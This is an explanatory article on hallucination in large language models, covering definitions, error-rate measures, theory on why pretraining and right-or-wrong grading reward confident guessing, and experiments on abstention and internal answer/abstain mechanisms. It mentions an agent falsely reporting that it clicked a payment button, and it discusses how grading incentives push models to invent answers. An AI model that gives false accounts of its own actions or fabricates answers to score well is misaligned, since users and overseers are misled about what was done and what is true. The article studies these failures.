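# Hallucination in large language models, its persistence in reasoning modes, and how users calibrate their trust

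## What a hallucination is and how its rate is calculated

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, including the answers given by chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models sometimes hallucinate. A hallucination is generated content that is false, or that isn't supported by the source it should be based on, but is presented as if it were sound. It is written as fluently and confidently as the rest of the model's output. Models that reason at length before they answer still hallucinate. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, acknowledged in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that its GPT-5 model hallucinated significantly less, especially when reasoning, but had not stopped.

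The simplest kind of hallucination is a false statement of fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind that post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

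Invented citations look more convincing because they are detailed. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, DeepSeek's chatbot answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard University, 2005. Kalai's dissertation has another title, and he finished it in 2001. ChatGPT and Meta's Llama each gave a different title and year, also wrong.

A model can also add a claim that is missing from its source document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a news article reports that a company called TechCorp missed its revenue forecast and that its chief executive blamed supply problems. The summary says she praised the company's strong performance, which she does nowhere in the article. The paper also covers false reports of work done by agents, which are language models that act through other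 software, such as a web browser. An agent might report that it clicked "Submit" on a payment page where the only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The user would then wrongly believe that the payment had gone through.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and starts again. The pick usually involves some chance, which is how one question can bring three different birthdays. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A further stage, post-training, turns the result into a usable assistant. Nothing in the pretraining text marks a statement as true or false, as OpenAI points out, and a false sentence comes out of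 the same procedure as a true one. (Why the outcome is so often a confident guess, when "I don't know" was available, has a good deal to do with how developers train and test models.)

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before its answer, which then continues from that text. Many chatbots offer this as a "thinking mode" setting, often with an adjustable amount of effort. The term is used loosely, and the survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes systems that sample several attempts or use tools.

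The written steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Companies show it in full, as a summary, or not at all, and a reader who has only the summary cannot tell what happened in the steps it leaves out. Even a full trace may not record the computation that led to the answer. Trace faithfulness refers to whether the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. A coherent trace in which every statement is correct can still be unfaithful if the model reached its answer some other way. Reading the trace closely cannot show whether it is faithful. Yu and colleagues note that this requires an intervention, such as changing a step and checking whether the answer also changes.

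With web search, a model issues a query and the text of the returned pages is added to its input alongside the question. This helps most when the model lacks a fact that somebody has published. On *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult multi-turn conversations, search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, though for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode the rate on legal cases rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. Liu and colleagues give reasons why search cannot eliminate hallucination. A model may misread a page or fail to resolve a conflict between the page and what it learned in training. Some questions, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled, require inference because no page contains the answer.

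### True of the world, or supported by the source

Factuality is whether a claim is true of the world, and source faithfulness is whether the document the model was working from supports it. Everyday talk of accuracy often doesn't distinguish the two. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user gives a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, which is true but contradicts the text the user supplied. Conversely, a summary of a mistaken article can be faithful to the article but false.

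Researchers classify hallucinations using several pairs of terms that do not correspond to one another. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguished closed-domain hallucinations, in which the model adds to a text it should have kept to, from open-domain ones, which are false claims about the world made without reference to any text. Other researchers call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the supplied text. In work on summaries, the opposite term, extrinsic, meant a claim that the source can neither confirm nor refute, but Kalai and colleagues use it for claims that contradict the training data or external reality.

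Liu and colleagues try to end the confusion with a formal definition. Whoever runs the test has to specify a reference world *W*, which may be an article, an encyclopedia or the current state of a web page. They also specify a view *V*, the part of *W* that the model can see for a given input *x*, and a conflict policy *P*, which settles which source wins when two disagree. The output *y* then breaks down into separate claims, *C(y)*, and a truth function *T* marks each claim *c* as true, false or unknown. One false claim is enough:

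*y* hallucinates with respect to (*W*, *P*) if and only if some *c* in *C(y)* has *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

The reply about Holmes is a hallucination under the policy "the passage overrides outside knowledge" and a correct answer under the policy "the real world overrides the passage". Stating the policy is a modest improvement because it lets two researchers who disagree about the reply see that they chose different policies.

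This count excludes claims marked unknown, which is too lenient for some tasks. Yu and colleagues use a different criterion depending on the task. If an answer must be based on a supplied document, an unsupported claim is a failure even if it is true. In an open search, failing to find a source does not show that a claim is false. A usable definition therefore needs to cover false claims in answers to open questions and unsupported claims in answers tied to a document.

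### Outdated answers, reasoning errors and deception

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as content that conflicts with the model's training data or input. Its example is a chatbot's glowing description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. The definition excludes answers that are merely out of date. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may say that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021, which has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024 but agrees with its training data. Newer information would correct this error, whereas the bookstore error requires a model that declines to answer. The definition is hard to apply because most developers do not disclose their training data. Bang and colleagues had to assume that the data included Wikipedia, and to ask about invented things that could not be in it. A test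 with an ordinary answer key marks both the Tokyo and Storyhouse answers wrong without distinguishing between them.

A reasoning error starts from correct information and goes wrong through an invalid inference or a miscount. Researchers disagree about whether such errors count as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten separate trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. They class this as hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, consider it unhelpful to group systematic reasoning failures with arbitrary invention. Liu and colleagues also exclude planning mistakes, so an agent that understands a page correctly but clicks the wrong button has made an error but has not hallucinated.

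They also exclude cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but its training or prompt has pushed it towards a confident answer anyway. This exclusion is harder to defend. The wrong birthdays could well be such cases, yet the formula above counts them as hallucinations because it uses only the claims in the output, not what caused them. A reader cannot tell these cases from other wrong answers by reading the output, and most tests are not designed to distinguish them.

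A system deceives when it conceals or misrepresents something in pursuit of a goal, so a false statement alone is not enough evidence of deception. Yu and colleagues stress that an answer can be false, persistent and self-contradictory without showing any such intent. To support a claim of deception, an experimenter would have to test whether the model had access to the truth and whether the falsehood appears and disappears as the incentives change. Without such tests, the agent that reports clicking a button that is not there can only be said to have made a false report, because it may have an incorrect representation of the page.

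### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarization took it over, and as models became better at answering questions without any source, it spread to factual errors in general. Psychiatrists use the word for something quite different, a sensory experience with no external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experience to go wrong. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling in incorrect details without recognizing them as incorrect, while admitting that fewer people understand it. The US standards agency NIST uses "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI, and a footnote there records the view of some commenters that "hallucination" attributes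 human characteristics to machines. (A patient who confabulates is also human, so the gain on that score is small.)

The replacement term, "confabulation", already has two meanings. NIST uses it for any false content that a model states confidently, and for output that departs from the input. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model that confabulates in this sense, when asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, will sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Their definition excludes a misconception that the model repeats every time because its training data contained it.

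Some philosophers argue that "bullshit" would be a better word than "hallucination". Harry Frankfurt used it for speech produced with indifference to the truth, whereas lying involves intending someone to believe what the speaker thinks is false. These philosophers say that developers build language models to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it, and that this design produces true and false sentences alike. On this view, models don't try to represent the world accurately, so a false output is not a failed attempt to do so. The argument only requires "soft" bullshit, which is mere indifference to the truth. "Hard" bullshit requires an intention to mislead people about one's aims, and whether a program can have intentions is controversial. The philosophers also think the word "hallucination" suggests a bad solution, connecting the model to real sources. That point was stronger in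 2024 than it is now, given that search halved one model's hallucination rate on *HalluHard*.

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, asks for concepts that identify specific kinds of faulty output instead of a blanket judgement. If indifference to truth is what makes something bullshit, a model's correct answers are bullshit too, so the word can't be used to count errors. "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but nearly all the measurements use it.

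### Calibrated models and calibrated trust

Model calibration is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates this with weather forecasting: when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of such days. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If it is right on one question in five and attaches 20% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. OpenAI makes a similar point with a small model that has learned no Māori and can answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, whereas a model that has learned some Māori has to estimate how reliable its knowledge is. Even a calibrated model may give an answer to which it assigns a low probability, when abstention (declining to answer) would have served the user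 better.

Users also have a calibration problem, which engineers studied in autopilots and factory controls long before chatbots. The standard account is Lee and See's 2004 research review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from that attitude. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trusting a system beyond its capabilities, or overtrust, leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Distrust, or trusting a system less than its capabilities justify, leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

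Two more of Lee and See's terms, resolution and specificity, apply well to chatbots. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a model that is right half the time about as much as one that is nearly always right has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. For example, a user might trust a chatbot to shorten a letter but not to cite a court case, or trust it more when search is on. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, apply Lee and See's scheme to language models and replace "distrust" with "undertrust" to emphasize the opportunities people miss when they are too cautious.

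Calibrated trust in a language model is reliance that matches how reliable the model is on the task at hand. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. A user who knows a model's average accuracy can still rely on it too much. If the model is right nine times in ten and the user accepts every answer, one accepted answer in ten is wrong. To avoid this, the user needs some sign of which answers are wrong. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also warns that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who find a model right on subjects they know will come to trust it on others.

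### Three rates from one set of answers

When a question has a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain. OpenAI published the percentage of each outcome for two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The table gives these results as counts per 100 questions, along with the three error rates in common use. *C* is the number of correct answers, *W* the number of wrong answers, and *A* the number of abstentions.

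| | Calculation | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | *C* | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | *W* | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | *A* | 1 | 52 |
| Wrong share of all questions | *W* / (*C* + *W* + *A*) | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong share of answers given | *W* / (*C* + *W*) | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong share of misses | *W* / (*W* + *A*) | 99% | 33% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But accuracy counts wrong answers and abstentions the same way, so it doesn't show that o4-mini answered nearly every question while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half. Compared with o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains 51 points more often and gives wrong answers 49 points less often, a much larger difference than the gap in accuracy. These are net figures for two models that differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so they don't show what either would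 have done on a particular question.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses *p* points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75*p* and gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, scores 22 − 26*p*. The scores are equal when *p* = 2/49, or about 0.04, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is better if a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a correct answer does good. With a full point off for each error, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

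The three rates measure different things. The wrong share of all questions is the number of false answers a user will get per hundred questions, and by that measure the newer model is almost three times better. The wrong share of answers given is the chance that an answer is false once the model has given one. The newer model improves much less on this measure, and when it did answer one of these questions, it was wrong more often than right. The wrong share of misses is how often a model makes something up instead of abstaining when it fails to produce the right answer. When o4-mini failed, it almost always made something up.

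The wrong share of misses is the easiest rate to misread, because it ignores how often the model is right. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a wrong share of 100%. A model that gets 20 right and 40 wrong and abstains on 40 has a wrong share of only 50%, although it gave 40 times as many wrong answers. All three rates fall to zero if a model answers one question correctly and abstains on the rest, so none of them is very informative without the model's accuracy.

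Sources also use "hallucination rate" for different measures. OpenAI uses it for the share of all questions answered wrongly, and so in effect does its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a technical document for two models that anyone can download. Some leaderboards use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A reader who saw 75% for o4-mini in one place and 99% in another might think the model had got worse, though both figures come from the same answers.

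A hallucination rate also depends on the questions asked. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that o4-mini answered 75% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, but only 36% of those in PersonQA, a set of questions about people. It answered another 36% of the PersonQA questions correctly. The remaining 28% had neither a right nor a wrong answer, compared with less than 2% on SimpleQA, so the tendency to abstain also varies between tests. For long answers, the rate depends on whether the evaluator counts whole outputs or individual claims. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a page with one false claim out of forty counts as a hallucinating output, while an evaluator counting individual claims would report an error rate of 2.5%.

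## Why models give confident false answers: theory and measurements inside models

An explanation of hallucination has to cover where a false answer, such as a wrong birthday, comes from and why the model gives it instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues explain the first with a theorem about pretraining and the second with an argument about how developers grade models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their paper published in *Nature*, adds an experiment on four commercial models.

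### Judging text and writing it

The theorem relates writing valid text to judging whether a statement is valid. A system that reliably writes valid statements can also judge validity, because it gives valid statements a high probability and invalid ones a low probability. So if no system can reliably judge some kind of statement, no system can reliably write valid statements of that kind.

Kalai and colleagues make this exact with a yes-or-no problem they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts from the training distribution. The other half are plausible errors picked at random, each as likely as any other. To use a language model as the judge, they label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. Even if the training text contains no errors at all, every pretrained model obeys

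*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here *err* is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, and *m* is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model misjudges. |*V*|/|*E*| is the ratio of valid texts to erroneous ones, which is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the total probability those texts have in the training distribution.

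Suppose one person's birthday never appears in the training text, and a model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It misjudges only the valid half, so *m* is one half. *δ* is zero because no date is above the cut-off. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

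The proof deals separately with errors the judge accepts and valid texts it rejects. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. All the rejected texts, valid or not, have some total probability in the training distribution, and the total the model gives them must be within *δ* of that. Valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total, because there are at most |*V*| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must go to errors.

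Pretraining keeps *δ* small. If the model gave too much probability to the texts above the cut-off, scaling down their probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions, and a sufficiently flexible model will learn to do that.

This kind of calibration measures how closely the model's output matches the training text, not how accurate its confidence in an answer is. A chatbot that says "I don't know" about every obscure birthday may use that phrase far more often than its training text does. It would then be badly calibrated in this sense even if every confidence level it expressed were correct. The theorem therefore allows for a model that never hallucinates, provided post-training moves it away from imitating the training text.

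### Facts that appear once

The bound matters most for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a version for such facts, a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models that applies even when the training data is ideal. They noted that a model that gives every string some probability must hallucinate occasionally, so they focused on how often. The 2025 paper extended the bound to models that respond to prompts and can abstain.

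The minimum depends on the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, of which 800 repeat the birthdays of well-known people and 200 are about people who each appear once. The singleton rate is then 20%. By a method Alan Turing devised, this rate also estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source would be about someone not yet in the training text. A calibrated model states birthdays for such people about as often as they occur in the source, and each date it picks has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so nearly 20% of its birthday statements will be false.

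The model may well have memorized the 200 birthdays that were mentioned only once. Their number matters because it indicates how many other birthdays the model never saw.

In full, the bound holds with at least 99% probability and reads

*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *sr* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training statements and |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million statements, the two middle terms subtract about half a point and one and a half points, which leaves 18% minus *δ*. With only 10,000 statements the third term alone is about 90 points and the bound says nothing. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate when *N* is large, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

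Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They then deliberately miscalibrated a model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, and the effect was strongest where many facts appeared only once. Both results match the theorem's predictions, but the simulations used only a few thousand examples, so the results may not apply to commercial chatbots.

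The singleton rate does not explain well why models invent references, a well-known kind of hallucination. Publications appear on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, so few of them should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their bound still applies, because a poor model also misclassifies outputs as valid or invalid, but in this case it gives no way to predict the hallucination rate from the training data.

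Letter-counting errors are another result of a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK partly because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and counts correctly. False claims in the training text also cause errors, as do questions unlike anything in that text. Some questions, such as what an encrypted message contains, are too hard for any computer to answer.

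### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim that no computable language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training. Their proof uses Cantor's diagonalization method. They list all the models, in every state of training, and all the possible questions. They then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, from the second model's answer to the second question, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. If the truth for the nth question instead differs from all the answers the first n models give to it, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

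The proof is valid, but it shows less than the title suggests. Its "truth" is a function constructed to contradict the models, with no connection to real facts such as birthdays or court cases. The definition also counts any output that doesn't exactly match the single correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know."

A model can answer infinitely many questions wrong and still be wrong very rarely, if people hardly ever ask those questions. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, but hardly anybody asks one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small even when a model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, although this may require an enormous amount of training data.

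Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. On OpenAI's website, they argue that hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain.

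The counterexample is correct, but abstaining leaves questions unanswered. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. The limit is strict for some sets of questions, such as which statements are proved or refuted by a consistent formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. Suppose a program should say "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, and may abstain on all the others. If the program always finishes, it must make a mistake or abstain on at least one statement the theory proves or refutes.

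The limit doesn't apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where a program can answer every question. Imamura also points out that the theorem is about the worst case and gives no estimate of how often real chatbots hallucinate. Under all of these results, a chatbot can still admit that it doesn't know a birthday.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which uses other language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user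 scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so an invented answer may still outscore "I don't know".

Developers use these scores to choose training data, designs and methods, and the paper argues that this is how guessing persists through post-training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training. If reward models give higher scores to long, confident answers, the model learns to make up detailed answers.

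The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different grading schemes. Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though the model scored slightly below o4-mini on accuracy.

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a wrong answer loses *L* points, while a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. If a model's answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

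*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*.

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above *t* can therefore set *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*.

- For *t* = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 point. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 40% the expected score is −0.2, and it should abstain.
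- For *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right now has an expected score of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. At 95% it is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5.

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but it should be 3, as in the *Nature* version.) Awarding *t* points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case *t* = 0, in which a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

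Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a question that states how answers will be scored. They argue that no single penalty for errors suits every use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. If the question states the penalty, one model can be the best at every penalty level by guessing when told to guess and holding back when told that errors are heavily penalized. They concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric may not behave well in ordinary use.

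### Tests of the proposal

The experiment in the *Nature* paper tested models that were current in February 2026 on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. The researchers added a simple safeguard: each model answered twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results when the questions included no information about scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

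| Model | Correct, no safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but it also lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. When the question stated the rubric, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, where the models had to answer and used the second attempt to choose the better of two answers.

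Without the safeguard, the models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but they remained overconfident and did not abstain often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates two effects that the proposal combines: offering the model a way to abstain, and stating a threshold. He tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should make models abstain more, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5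 points without it.

Some of the decisions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of confidence. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at a stricter one. On average, 13.5% of the questions broke this pattern, and in one of the 12 versions 40% did. Moon also showed models one of their own candidate answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. The prompt supplied the probability in this test, so the models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't be the whole problem.

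Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold, with limited success. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, the model answered only 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%, so the model had learned to respond to particular wording. A second version, trained on more thresholds, did answer less as the threshold rose, but the same added line also undid its tendency to abstain.

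These results suggest that a high abstention rate doesn't prove a model is adjusting to the stakes. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also hardly responded to the penalty. The four commercial models did respond, and Moon tested none of the largest models, so the results don't refute the proposal for those. But changing a test's instructions may do little by itself for models whose training never rewarded following such instructions.

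### Recognition of familiar names

Researchers have searched models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, for signs that a model giving a wrong answer should have abstained. Tests that look only at a model's answers can't show whether such signs exist. Two studies of models released in 2024 found patterns in the activations, called features, that respond to whether a name is familiar to the model.

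Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that were active for films, cities and people the models could recall facts about, and other features that were active for names they did not know. When they strengthened the unknown-name features, the chat model refused questions about things it knew, and when they strengthened the known-name features, it invented details about things it didn't know.

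Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" response is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. The model declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. When the researchers switched on the features for known answers, it said that he plays chess. The model can also give a false answer without this intervention if a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. For example, it recognized the name of a prominent AI researcher and credited him with a paper that other people wrote.

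Changing the features in these experiments changed the answers, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. But the experiments cover only a few models and mostly questions about named things. A feature for a familiar name is also a crude guide to what a model can answer correctly, since the feature may be active for a person whose birthday the model gets wrong.

### The decision to answer or abstain

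Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the decision to answer or abstain in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model produced its first token, they took the highest score for any token that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score for any token that begins an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure". If this difference, the margin, is positive, it predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

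They used three sets of 1,000 questions. One contained questions with no definite answer, another paired questions with passages that sometimes lacked the answer, and the third required several steps of reasoning with a document sometimes missing. They measured how well the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.811, and the 30 combinations of model and question set ranged from 0.640 to 0.913.

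So the models distinguished the two kinds of question to some extent, but the margin still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% in the best model, 41% in the worst).

To find which parts of a model produce this result, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of its small processing units. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the gates first towards open and then towards closed. The units that matter are those whose gates resist this push, and a median of 5.2% of units did. Among these, units in earlier layers built up a preference for answering, while units in later layers shifted the model towards abstention, often too weakly to reverse that preference. Even when the researchers multiplied the later units' effect by 1,000, the models answered about as many unanswerable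 questions as before.

A small separate program used the activity of these units to decide whether to answer or abstain. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those based on the model's own margin, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. The improvement carried over to question sets the program had not been trained on, and the team repeated it in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The units therefore held information that the model's own decision did not use. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations are failures of control rather than of knowledge.

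That conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because these experiments mainly test whether a model can detect a defect in a question, which is a different ability from detecting a gap in its own memory. A question is unanswerable for everyone if it has no definite answer or if the passage it relies on is missing the relevant sentence. Adam Kalai's birthday, by contrast, has an answer that some systems can give and others can't.

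### Detecting gaps in a model's knowledge

One way to look for such gaps is to ask the same question repeatedly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains the idea: if a model gives incompatible answers to one question, it has no stable answer of its own. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy in 2024. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

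*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Three answers with the same meaning give *H* = 0. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai would give ln 3, or about 1.1, the highest value possible with three answers. Grouping by meaning matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would otherwise look like disagreement. By design the method misses repeated misconceptions, and it costs several answers for each one the user sees.

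The two-answer safeguard in the *Nature* experiment is a rougher version of the same idea. It cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about 30 percentage points and its correct ones by 7, so roughly four in five of the withheld answers were wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro, about two in three were wrong. Disagreement between answers is therefore a useful warning even in large commercial models, though withholding those answers also removes some correct ones.

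Models also show some selectivity when they decide for themselves whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. With no scoring rule, it answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When told never to abstain, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. If its answers to the questions it had already attempted stayed about the same, it got only about one in ten of the previously declined questions right, compared with more than four in ten of those it had chosen to answer.

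A wider test pointed in the same direction. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how often four reasoning models abstained on questions they had earlier answered correctly and incorrectly. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, the models abstained more often on questions they had answered incorrectly, even though accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%. But, as the title indicates, the confidence models report depends more on their commitment to an answer than on whether it is correct.

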